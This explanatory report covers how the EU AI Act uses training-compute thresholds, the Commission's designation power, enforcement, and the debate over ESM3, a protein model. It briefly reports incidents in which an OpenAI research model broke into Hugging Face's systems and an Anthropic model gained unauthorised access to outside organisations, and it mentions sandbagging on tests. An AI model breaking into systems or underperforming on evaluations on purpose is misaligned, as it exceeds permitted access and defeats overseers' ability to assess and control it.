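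Generating the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in training and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Leaving out the attempts would have reduced the total by a factor of more than 500. Erben and colleagues would count them because the games depended on the model's state at the time and would have been of little use for training a different model. The ratio is probably different for language models, and few developers publish theirs. According to an early 2025 estimate cited by Erben and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on the stages after pre-training.

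### The lower figure of 10^23

The 10^25 FLOP presumption applies only to general-purpose models, so a provider first has to determine whether its model is one. The Act's definition doesn't specify how wide a range of tasks such a model must handle, so the guidelines add the 10^23 FLOP indicator for models that generate language, images or video.

The Commission chose 10^23 because it is roughly the compute developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. It had first proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. It based that figure partly on small research models built by universities and non-profit groups, which it then decided were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The Stack, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126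 that might be.

For this indicator, providers count only the compute that directly updates the parameters. They use the broader total, which also includes compute spent on synthetic data and other activities, to check whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

The indicator can wrongly include or exclude a model, and in either case the definition takes precedence. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather. A weather model could therefore exceed 10^25 FLOP without triggering any of the duties in Articles 53 and 55, because the presumption applies only to general-purpose models.

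### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further on their own data. Article 25 covers companies that change the purpose of a system, but the Act does not specify when someone who changes a model becomes its provider. Under the Commission's indicative threshold, which is again based on compute, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if its own training used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

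A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and almost no modification comes close to that. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, built its model Tülu 405B on top of Llama. One stage taught the model to prefer better answers and raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly one part in 80,000 of Llama's total. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently reach a third, and says the rule is mainly meant for the future.

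The rule uses a fraction because further training on the same amount of text takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed compute threshold would have been easy to exceed with a large model and almost impossible to exceed with a small one.

A modifier often cannot find out how much compute the original model took to train. If it cannot estimate the figure either, it uses a third of the relevant threshold in place of a third of the original model's compute. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. For the largest models, a third of 10^25 is much less than a third of the compute they took, so by keeping that compute secret, their makers can cause companies that build on them to take on legal duties at a lower level of compute.

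A company that retrains an ordinary general-purpose model enough to cross the threshold has to document only its own changes and data. If it retrains a systemic-risk model to that extent, it takes on the Article 55 duties for the modified model and has to notify the Commission, because the law presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen the effects of such extensive retraining.

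### Models that never leave the company

The duties for model providers apply when they place a model on the EU market, whether by selling access or by offering a free download or a chatbot. It is less obvious whether the duties apply when a company trains a model above 10^25 FLOP and uses it only in-house.

The question of whether the Act covers internal-only models became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume the Act excludes such models.

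The guidelines partly support this. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A bank that used its own unreleased model to decide on customers' loans would be covered. A laboratory that only tests a new model probably would not be, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

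A model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products falls between these cases. The company could call this use research, while a regulator could call it essential to the service. The Commission also considers a model's life to begin at the start of pre-training and expects providers to manage systemic risk throughout. This supports applying the duties before release if the company eventually releases the model, but it is less clear what they would apply to if it never does.

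Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) believes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but warns that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported.

### Enforcement since August 2026

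For the first year after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, the Commission had no power to enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to:

- demand information and documents (Article 91)
- carry out its own evaluations of a model (Article 92)
- require the provider to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93)
- fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101)

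For any company with a turnover above €500 million, the percentage limit on fines is higher than the fixed limit. Failing to notify the Commission that a model has crossed the threshold can itself lead to a fine. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

A provider can make supervision easier by following an approved code of practice, a voluntary set of measures for meeting the duties. The Commission then focuses on whether the provider follows the code, and may take its adherence into account when setting a fine. A provider that doesn't follow a code has to explain its own methods and can expect more requests for information.

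According to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the news site Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In September a spokesman for the Commission said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

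In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies the AI Office had questioned. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the questions to the Hugging Face break-in and to an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's account of that report, the two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

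The AI Office may not be able to settle much from documents even when it gets them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. The compute threshold determines which providers have to evaluate their models for systemic risk, but it gives the AI Office no standard for judging whether they have tested enough.

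## Designation of models below the threshold under Annex XIII

A model can be dangerous even if its training compute is below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A chat model learns a little about almost everything, and most of its training is on subjects that raise no safety concerns. A model trained only on proteins or DNA uses all its training compute for biology, so it could be better at designing a harmful protein than a chat model trained with a hundred times as much compute.

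The Act addresses this objection by allowing the Commission to designate a particular model as belonging in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this power, in Article 51(1)(b), covers models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold. The provider of a designated model has the same duties under Article 55 as the provider of the largest chat model.

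To be designated, however, a dangerous model must also have "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" high-impact capabilities, which are those of the most advanced general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads Article 51 as also requiring a model to pose a systemic risk as Article 3 defines it, so a leading model with near-perfect guardrails might fall outside the class. The Commission does not accept guardrails as a reason to leave a model out. This disagreement matters less in practice for small models, since anyone who wants to designate one will probably start from a specific harm.

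A bigger limit is that Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission can designate a small model, but not a specialised one unless it is also general-purpose.

### The seven criteria

*Annex XIII* lists seven criteria, lettered (a) to (g), that the Commission has to take into account. Points (a) to (c) measure what went into the model:

- (a) the number of parameters
- (b) the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens
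- (c) the amount of computation used for training, in FLOP or through substitutes such as cost, time or energy consumption

The measures of training compute in point (c) of Annex XIII will usually count against designating a model below the threshold. The numbers of parameters and training tokens add little, since together they largely determine compute. Data quality can add more, because a developer that chooses its training data carefully may get an unusually capable model for the compute it uses, and point (b) allows the Commission to take that into account.

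Point (d) covers modalities, meaning the kinds of input and output a model handles, such as text to image. The Commission has to consider the state of the art for each modality and the specific type of inputs and outputs, for which the annex's only example is "biological sequences". This criterion identifies what sort of abilities a model might have but not how good they are, since a poor DNA model and an excellent one can have identical inputs and outputs.

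Point (e) is the direct measure of capability. It covers benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how easily it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use. The European Commission says in its FAQ on AI agents that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. The annex sets no threshold for any of these capability measures, though the JRC (2025) coordinated experts who worked on methods for categorising models.

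Points (f) and (g) concern market reach. Point (f) is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. This is presumed once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Point (g) is the number of registered end-users, for which no threshold is given.

Passing 10,000 business users has a much weaker effect than passing 10^25 FLOP. It meets one criterion out of seven, and nothing changes for the model's provider until the Commission makes a decision, whereas a model that passes 10^25 FLOP is in the systemic-risk class unless its provider rebuts the presumption. The 10,000 figure also counts only registered users. A company that downloads a model's weights (its parameters) from a public website may never be counted, so an open model could have far more business users than its provider's records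 suggest.

The annex does not specify how many criteria a model must meet or how much weight each one carries. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page calls for "an overall assessment". It also suggests that significant market impact through reach could be enough, and Article 51 refers to capabilities *or* an impact. But Article 3 defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission, and eventually a court, would have to decide which provision carries more weight for a chatbot with mediocre capabilities and 50,000 business customers.

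### From alert to reassessment

The Commission can open a case on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The Commission appointed 60 independent experts to this panel for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51. The designation power in Article 52(4) refers only to alerts about a concrete risk, yet DATUREX's *Recital 113* page describes the panel's alerts as a way to tell the AI Office about models that may belong in the systemic-risk class. The mismatch shouldn't matter much, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative after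 reading an alert.

An alert must include the facts, the panel's reasons and a point of contact for the provider, according to the text of Article 90 on ai-act-law.eu. The Commission does not have to act on it. If it decides to, it first informs the AI Board, where the member states sit, and can then use its investigative powers to assess the matter. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can ask for a model's weights and source code and for any access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly as evaluators.

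That regulation covers evaluations and fines, but its stated scope does not include designation. The procedure for designation therefore consists of a few sentences in Article 52 and the Commission's guidelines. The provider must comply with Article 55 from the moment the Commission informs it of the decision. If a provider should have notified the Commission and did not, the Commission can also designate its model, but the duties then apply from the day the model met the condition.

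The provider of a designated model must wait at least six months after the decision before asking for a reassessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but can decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. A provider that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start has no new reasons to offer, so it would have to go to the EU courts.

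The most promising new reason for removing a designation may be that competitors have improved, because a designated chat model could fall behind the most advanced models without changing. Removal is sensible if the worry was that the model was at the frontier, but makes less sense if the worry was a specific danger, such as help with designing a toxin, which remains when somebody else builds a better model.

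### The proposal to designate ESM3

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed argument for designating a specialised model. ESM3 is a family of protein models from EvolutionaryScale. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape determines what the protein does. ESM3 represents the chain, the shape and the function as tokens, much as a language model represents text.

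A user gives ESM3 partial information about a protein, such as a stretch of its chain or keywords for its function, and the model predicts the rest. Its developers used it to design a new fluorescent protein. Users can compare thousands of variants on a computer before making any in a laboratory. This helps with designing medicines and vaccines, but it could also help somebody trying to make a pathogen more harmful.

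The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download for academic research. The 7-billion and 98-billion-parameter versions are available only through EvolutionaryScale's interface, which has safety filters. Qureshi and colleagues focus on the smallest version because it would be the easiest for a malicious user to copy and run.

The case for designation depends on four claims:

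1. ESM3 is a general-purpose model.
2. Its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.
3. It creates a systemic risk by making biological weapons easier to develop.
4. The duties in Article 55 would reduce that risk.

The table applies the Annex XIII criteria to ESM3.

| Criterion | ESM3 | Does it favour designation? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 1.4 billion, 7 billion or 98 billion | No; Llama 3.1 405B has over four times as many as the largest version |
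| (b) Training data | 771 billion tokens | Not by size, which is about a twentieth of Llama's; perhaps by quality |
| (c) Training compute | About 10^24 FLOP | No; a tenth of the threshold |
| (d) Modalities | Protein sequence, structure and function | Yes; the annex mentions biological sequences |
| (e) Capability | Leading protein design when it came out in 2024; several protein tasks with little retraining | Yes in comparison with other protein models; doubtful in comparison with general models |
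| (f) Business users | Qureshi and colleagues give no figure | Unknown |
| (g) End-users | Qureshi and colleagues give no figure | Unknown |

So the proposal relies almost entirely on points (d) and (e). It could still succeed, because the annex requires no minimum score and designation is meant to cover models with modest inputs. However, the Commission would have to decide which models to compare ESM3 with. Point (d) refers to the state of the art for each modality, which supports comparing it with other protein models. But Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced *general-purpose* models. ESM3 may well have outperformed those at protein design when it was released, though it cannot write prose or code.

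### How much compute did the open model take?

There is probably a mistake in the compute figure. Qureshi and colleagues say that the smallest version of ESM3 took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models. But the standard formula gives a very different result:

6 × 1.4 × 10^9 parameters × 7.71 × 10^11 tokens ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The small model's developers would have had to train it on the whole data set about 165 times to reach 1.07 × 10^24. The 98-billion-parameter model would have reached that figure in two to three passes, so the figure fits the large model much better.

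If so, the open version is below the 10^23 indicator by a factor of about 15, and it took less than a thousandth of the compute at which the systemic-risk presumption begins. The proposal would then be combining the compute of the large version, which sits behind safety filters, with the accessibility of the small one, which anyone can download. The small model could still be harmful, and the Commission could in principle designate it, but its compute is no reason to treat it as general-purpose.

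### Is a biology model general-purpose?

Under the Act's definition, companies must be able to build the model into other systems. ESM3 easily meets this condition, because other software can use its predictions to rank mutations or choose candidates for laboratory tests. It is less clear whether ESM3 displays "significant generality" and can do a wide range of distinct tasks, because the Act does not say whether generality within one field is enough.

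The Commission's guidelines suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose AI model. Their indicator requires a model that can generate language, or images or video from text, and ESM3 generates proteins. The Commission chose language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it believes that no other modality gives them such a wide range of capabilities. Its examples of models outside the definition include ones built specifically for modelling "weather patterns or physical systems". Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the guidelines give biology models no clear way to meet the definition.

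That conclusion is a little too strong, because under paragraph 20 of the guidelines the Act's definition takes precedence over the indicator. The weather and chess examples also do not rule out every scientific model, since they cover only models limited to a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines therefore make it harder to designate ESM3, but whether it can be designated still depends on the Act itself.

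The best argument for including ESM3 is Recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", should count as general. ESM3 is self-supervised, meaning that it learns by predicting hidden parts of its training data, and even the small version has more than a billion parameters. It can also generate new protein sequences, predict the shape of a known one, find a sequence that will fold into a given shape and label what a protein does. A specialist might reasonably call those distinct tasks. The Commission accepts that some image generators are general-purpose, although they produce only pictures.

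The Commission excludes even large models that can only transcribe speech, so it does not apply Recital 98 mechanically. If it did, almost any large model would be general-purpose. ESM3 also differs from an image generator, because everything ESM3 does concerns proteins, while an image generator can make pictures of anything and serve an advertiser, a teacher or a fraudster.

The mention of "biological sequences" in Annex XIII does not establish that a biology model can count as general-purpose, because the annex applies only to models that already do. The phrase would have a use even if no biology model qualified. A general chat model can also read and write DNA sequences, and doing so well would be a reason to examine it more closely.

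The law's purpose favours a broad reading of "general-purpose". Recital 110 names chemical and biological risks, including lower barriers to developing weapons, and the code of practice for general-purpose models treats them as a core systemic risk. A court that gave this purpose great weight might accept ESM3 as a general-purpose model. The narrower reading still seems more likely, since the term is an odd fit for a model limited to one class of molecules. EvolutionaryScale could also invoke Article 2(6), which excludes models built and put into service solely for scientific research, although its commercial licences would weaken that defence.

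If ESM3, a protein model, is not general-purpose, the Commission can't designate it, however dangerous it is. The use-based rules don't cover it either, because Annex III lists no uses in biological research. Its provider would therefore have no duties under the Act before selling it.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest several ways to close the gap. The quickest is for the Commission to read "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3 now, preferably while revising its guidelines. The revised guidelines could drop the language requirement or accept generality within a specialised field. This broader test would also cover other biology models, possibly including the protein structure predictor AlphaFold, and would subject them to the paperwork duties of Article 53 whether or not they were dangerous.

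A more precise solution would be to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model under Annex XIII, general-purpose or not. But an amendment would be slow, and lawmakers changed neither provision when they amended the Act in 2026. The last option is to use other laws, such as EU export controls on dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses). Those controls do not currently list biological AI models, and they would do little about misuse inside the EU.

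### How strong is the evidence of danger?

Even if ESM3 were general-purpose, the Commission would need evidence that it poses a systemic risk. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon.

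The number of steps matters because an attacker has to complete all of them. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is 0.8%. If a tool raises the chance at four of them to 60%, the overall chance roughly doubles, to 1.6%. A tool that helps modestly with several steps can therefore matter even if it doesn't solve any of them.

But that arithmetic assumes that none of the remaining steps is close to impossible. If an attacker has almost no chance of getting the materials or a suitable laboratory, better protein design hardly changes the result. The seven-step model combines those obstacles into a single step, a limitation that Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers also disagree about the size of the risk. Qureshi and colleagues cite Peppin and colleagues, who think current biological tools are unlikely to add to it in practice, while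 others expect AI to help attackers significantly.

The ratings for ESM3 are subjective judgements based on its documentation, not on experiments. They give the scientific panel enough reason to examine the model, but they would be weak support for a decision that EvolutionaryScale could challenge in court, especially since Annex XIII mentions evaluations and the Commission has the power to carry them out.

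### The American line for biological models

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with biology models more directly. It required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

This approach avoided the argument about generality. A developer needed to know only what kind of data it was using and how much compute it had spent, and it could check both before training ended. The resulting duty was mainly to report, which is lighter than the duties in Article 55, so including a harmless model by mistake did less harm.

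The large version of ESM3, at about 10^24 FLOP, would have exceeded the American threshold by a factor of ten. The open version, which anybody can download, would have been well below it if the estimate of 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP is right. A threshold low enough to include the open version would probably have covered many university projects too. A separate threshold for biology is therefore a better first filter for specialised models than 10^25 FLOP, although it would still have missed the open version.

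### No known designation so far

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Commission has designated any model under Annex XIII. Article 52(6) requires it to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but no such list appears to be public. The missing list is only weak evidence that no model has been designated, because the list should also include models above 10^25 FLOP, which certainly exist.

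The scientific panel has only just started work. The Commission had expected its AI Office to be able to act on the panel's alerts from August 2025, MLex reported, but it did not appoint the experts until June 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, the panel had contributed questions about recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and was still working out the scope of its first projects, one of which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The page mentions no alerts or designations, but this does not rule them out.

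Designation does not seem to have been a priority either. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission document from early 2026 moved the criteria for designating models down the list of rules to work on. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether this meant the Commission would adopt nothing on the subject in 2026. The Commission could still designate a model under the existing annex.

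### Models that regulators don't know about

The Commission can designate only models it knows about. Article 52(1) requires notice of any model with high-impact capabilities, but the Commission says that, for now, this duty applies only when a model passes 10^25 FLOP or results from a sufficiently large modification of a model that already has such capabilities. The developer of a small but dangerous model that meets neither condition therefore has no duty to notify the Commission.

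The AI Office can also receive complaints from the public and from companies that build on a model, as well as confidential reports from whistleblowers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. These channels work best when a model has many users or its developer has a large staff. Even then, they may be slow. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, and that incident involved one of the most closely watched AI companies in the world.

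*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026. The same staff also have to deal with the models above the threshold. Uuk summarises a November open letter to EU leaders, which warned that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and asked for the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. For a model below 10^25 FLOP, there is no declaration of compute to check.

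A team that size could still watch the better-known models. In 2025, Epoch AI counted a few hundred models that were or might be above 10^23 FLOP, which is a manageable number for a first look. Providers of general-purpose models generally have to show the AI Office their technical documentation on request. The main exception is for open-source models without systemic risk, so the AI Office may have the least documentation on the models that are easiest to copy.

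The Commission could also add benchmarks and indicators through a delegated act under Article 51(3), and the guidelines imply that new indicators could create new duties for providers to notify it. For example, if providers had to notify the Commission when a model reached a certain test score, the AI Office would learn about capable models trained with little compute. But the duty would apply only to general-purpose models, so it would probably still not cover a protein model.

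### Models whose weights are already public

Designation suits a closed, popular chat model just under 10^25 FLOP. Such a model is clearly general-purpose, the AI Office will have heard of it, and its provider can restrict what users do with it. An efficient model such as DeepSeek-V3 is also clearly general-purpose and well known, but its weights are public, so its provider has less control over how people use it.

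Designating a model cannot undo the release of its weights. The Commission can order a recall, but the copies on other people's computers will keep working. The open version of ESM3 has been available since 2024, so it is too late to control access to it, which would have been the most obvious way to reduce the risk.

Designation could still affect what the provider does next. It would also cover the provider's later versions from the same pre-training run, though a successor trained from scratch would need its own decision. For the larger versions of ESM3, designation would replace voluntary safety filters with a legal duty to assess and reduce the risk, and would require EvolutionaryScale to protect the weights from theft. These versions are a better target for designation than the open one, although the danger Qureshi and colleagues describe comes mainly from the open one.

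The AI Office can download an open-weight model and test it without asking anyone for access, but by then everyone else can download it too. To prevent a dangerous release, the Commission would have to act while only the developer knew what the model could do. Its emergency power to keep a model off the market requires preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act, and a provider below the threshold has no Article 55 duties to break until the Commission designates its model.

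## The case for training compute as a first filter

The Commission can designate a small model only after somebody has noticed it, whereas a compute threshold selects a model before anyone knows what it can do, and usually before it exists. Supporters see this as the threshold's main strength, and they do not claim that counting arithmetic operations measures danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" but still consider it the best available tool for deciding which models to examine. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues reach the same view from a legal perspective in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, as do Erben and colleagues in their report for the Joint Research Centre. Lennart Heim is an author of all three works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would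 be if they were independent.

### The filter argument

Heim and his co-authors argue roughly as follows:

1. Some general-purpose models may be able to cause harm on a large scale, and nobody can reliably tell which ones without examining them.
2. A thorough examination takes experts, time and money, so regulators and companies cannot examine every model.
3. The law therefore needs a quick way to select the models worth examining.
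4. The fact it uses for this must be known early, cheap to measure, open to outside checks and hard to manipulate. It should also pick out companies that can afford the duties.
5. Training compute meets these conditions better than any other measure.
6. The threshold will catch some harmless models, but the examination will show that they are harmless, and the law can then release them.

Heim and Koessler link compute to risk through a chain of three correlations. More compute generally lowers a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. A model with a lower loss is generally more capable. A more capable model can generally do more damage, because people can misuse it for worse purposes and because more people rely on it. None of these correlations is perfect. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well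 society can cope with an attack.

They advise lawmakers to attach lighter and more reversible duties to cruder measures, and to reserve expensive duties for measures that track risk more closely. Other laws already work like this. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and does a detailed study only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act makes online platforms assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU, which is reason to check a platform but not evidence that it is harmful.

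Heim and Koessler would not base most AI rules on training compute. They want rules on use to address discrimination in hiring or education, and they want copyright and privacy duties to apply to general-purpose models of every size. Their argument is therefore compatible with the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The case for a first filter holds up much better when the threshold catches a harmless model than when it misses a dangerous one, because only the models it catches are examined, and a missed one stays hidden. The AI researcher Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that small models increasingly outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues reply that the threshold doesn't have to catch them all, because the Commission can designate the rest. That safeguard is weak as long as the Commission has made no known designations and developers of small models rarely have to notify it.

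### What makes compute practical

A developer can calculate a model's training compute from the plans for the training run, but it can test the model's capabilities only after paying to train it. Knowing early that the rules will apply lets the developer protect the model from theft during training. Researchers have tried to forecast capabilities instead, but Heim and Koessler consider the forecasts highly unreliable because forecasters disagree so much.

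Compute is also easy to measure. Estimating it takes a few multiplications, whereas finding out whether a model could help build a biological weapon takes specialists, who may have to handle information that is sensitive for national security. Even their tests may not settle the question. Pistillo and colleagues point out that it is far harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one, since a better prompt might bring the ability out.

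Heim and Koessler would simplify the count further by including only pre-training compute, because companies fine-tune the same model many times and recounting after each round would be a burden. The Act counts more than pre-training, which makes its total harder to measure.

Cheating on compute is difficult because a developer that uses the same methods with less compute will usually get a less capable model, which is also less of a concern. Developers can cheat more easily on a known test by training a model to fail it while keeping the ability it was meant to detect, which researchers call sandbagging. Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress rather than evasion, but it still makes a fixed threshold less effective.

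The defenders are less united on how well outsiders can check compute. Heim and Koessler rate it as highly verifiable, because cloud companies can monitor a customer's use of chips without seeing the model's design or training data. Erben and colleagues are more cautious. A regulator could compare a provider's hardware-based and parameter-based estimates, and a gap of more than a factor of ten would be evidence of a problem, but a company that falsified both figures consistently could avoid detection. Cloud companies' records would help, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, a developer can split its training between several clouds, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider. Erben and colleagues don't expect comprehensive verification to be possible without new laws or international agreements. Checking capabilities from outside would be harder still,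 because the inspector might need access to the model itself.

The cost of a training run helps indicate whether a company can afford the duties. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $7 million in 2024, and for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million. These figures exclude staff and experiments. They are based on a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip, which Heim and Koessler call optimistic, and apparently on very efficient use of the chips. If the chips reached only 40% of their peak speed, the 10^25 run would cost nearly $13 million at the same rental price.

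Most university groups could not pay either sum, but a well-funded start-up could. Compute also keeps getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of AI chip compute a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, so a run that cost $7 million in mid-2024 would cost about half as much by late 2026. California's legislature addressed this in Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the final bill applied to a newly trained model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. Article 51(2) has no cost condition.

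Erben and colleagues considered a threshold based only on spending. It would measure much the same thing as compute, but regulators would have to adjust it as chips became cheaper, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments.

### Compute compared with ten other measures

Heim and Koessler rated compute and ten other measures on how well each would work as a trigger. The table gives most of their ratings. Effective compute adjusts training compute for better methods by estimating how much compute older methods would have needed for the same performance. Applications, meaning what people use the model for, are the closest match to the Act's intended purpose.

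| Measure | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to circumvent | Known before training | Outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
| Amount and quality of data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Yes | Medium to high |
| Architecture and training method | Low | Low | Low to medium | Yes | Medium |
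| Loss | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | No | Medium |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Applications | High for some risks, low for others | Medium | Medium | Sometimes | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |
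| Actual harm | High | Low | Medium | No | Medium |

Training compute gets only a medium rating for tracking risk, and seven of the other ten measures do better on at least some risks. It still comes out ahead overall because of the other criteria, especially timing. A filter that has to operate before training can use compute, but not loss, capability tests, effective compute, the number of users or actual harm.

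Compute does at least as well as parameters, data and architecture in every column, partly because it already reflects model size and the amount of data. Parameters are easy to count but easy to manipulate. A developer can remove some after training without making the model much worse, and a mixture-of-experts design can add many without making it much better. Data quality has no standard measure.

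The remaining candidates, applications and risk estimates, can both track risk better than compute does. But it rarely makes sense to ask about a general-purpose model's applications before it is trained, and risk estimates for such a new technology rely on little historical data and depend heavily on expert judgement.

So compute is the better filter if the filter has to work before training. If duties began only at release, capability tests would be a serious alternative, although they would need a lot of upkeep. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose a benchmark-based method that experts would update every six months, with safeguards against companies making their models underperform on purpose.

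Heim and Koessler call their ratings a first pass. They are judgements rather than measurements, and someone who cared most about the "tracks risk" column could reasonably choose a different metric.

### Early warning from the largest models

A compute threshold could be useful even if it missed many dangerous models. When a new scale of training produces a dangerous ability, the largest models should usually have it first. Better methods later let other developers reach the same ability with less compute. A regulator that watches a few very large models would therefore learn in advance what many smaller ones will be able to do. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare, for example by fixing the kind of software flaws that the new models are good at finding.

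For this reason, Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than every model above a fixed level of ability. They expect the largest training runs to stay informative because developers have tended to put savings from better methods into bigger models instead of spending less.

The warning matters more if new abilities arrive suddenly. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Early models in its development got almost nothing right on an arithmetic test. Scores jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and kept improving with scale.

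Some researchers think sudden jumps in test performance come from how the tests are scored. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, that rises to about 59%. The model's skill with digits may have improved steadily even though its score rose suddenly.

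Pistillo and colleagues answer that people often care about the all-or-nothing result, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. That seems right, but the early-warning argument doesn't really depend on sudden jumps. If abilities improve gradually, the largest models will still usually reach a given level first, and regulators will have a better chance of noticing a danger early.

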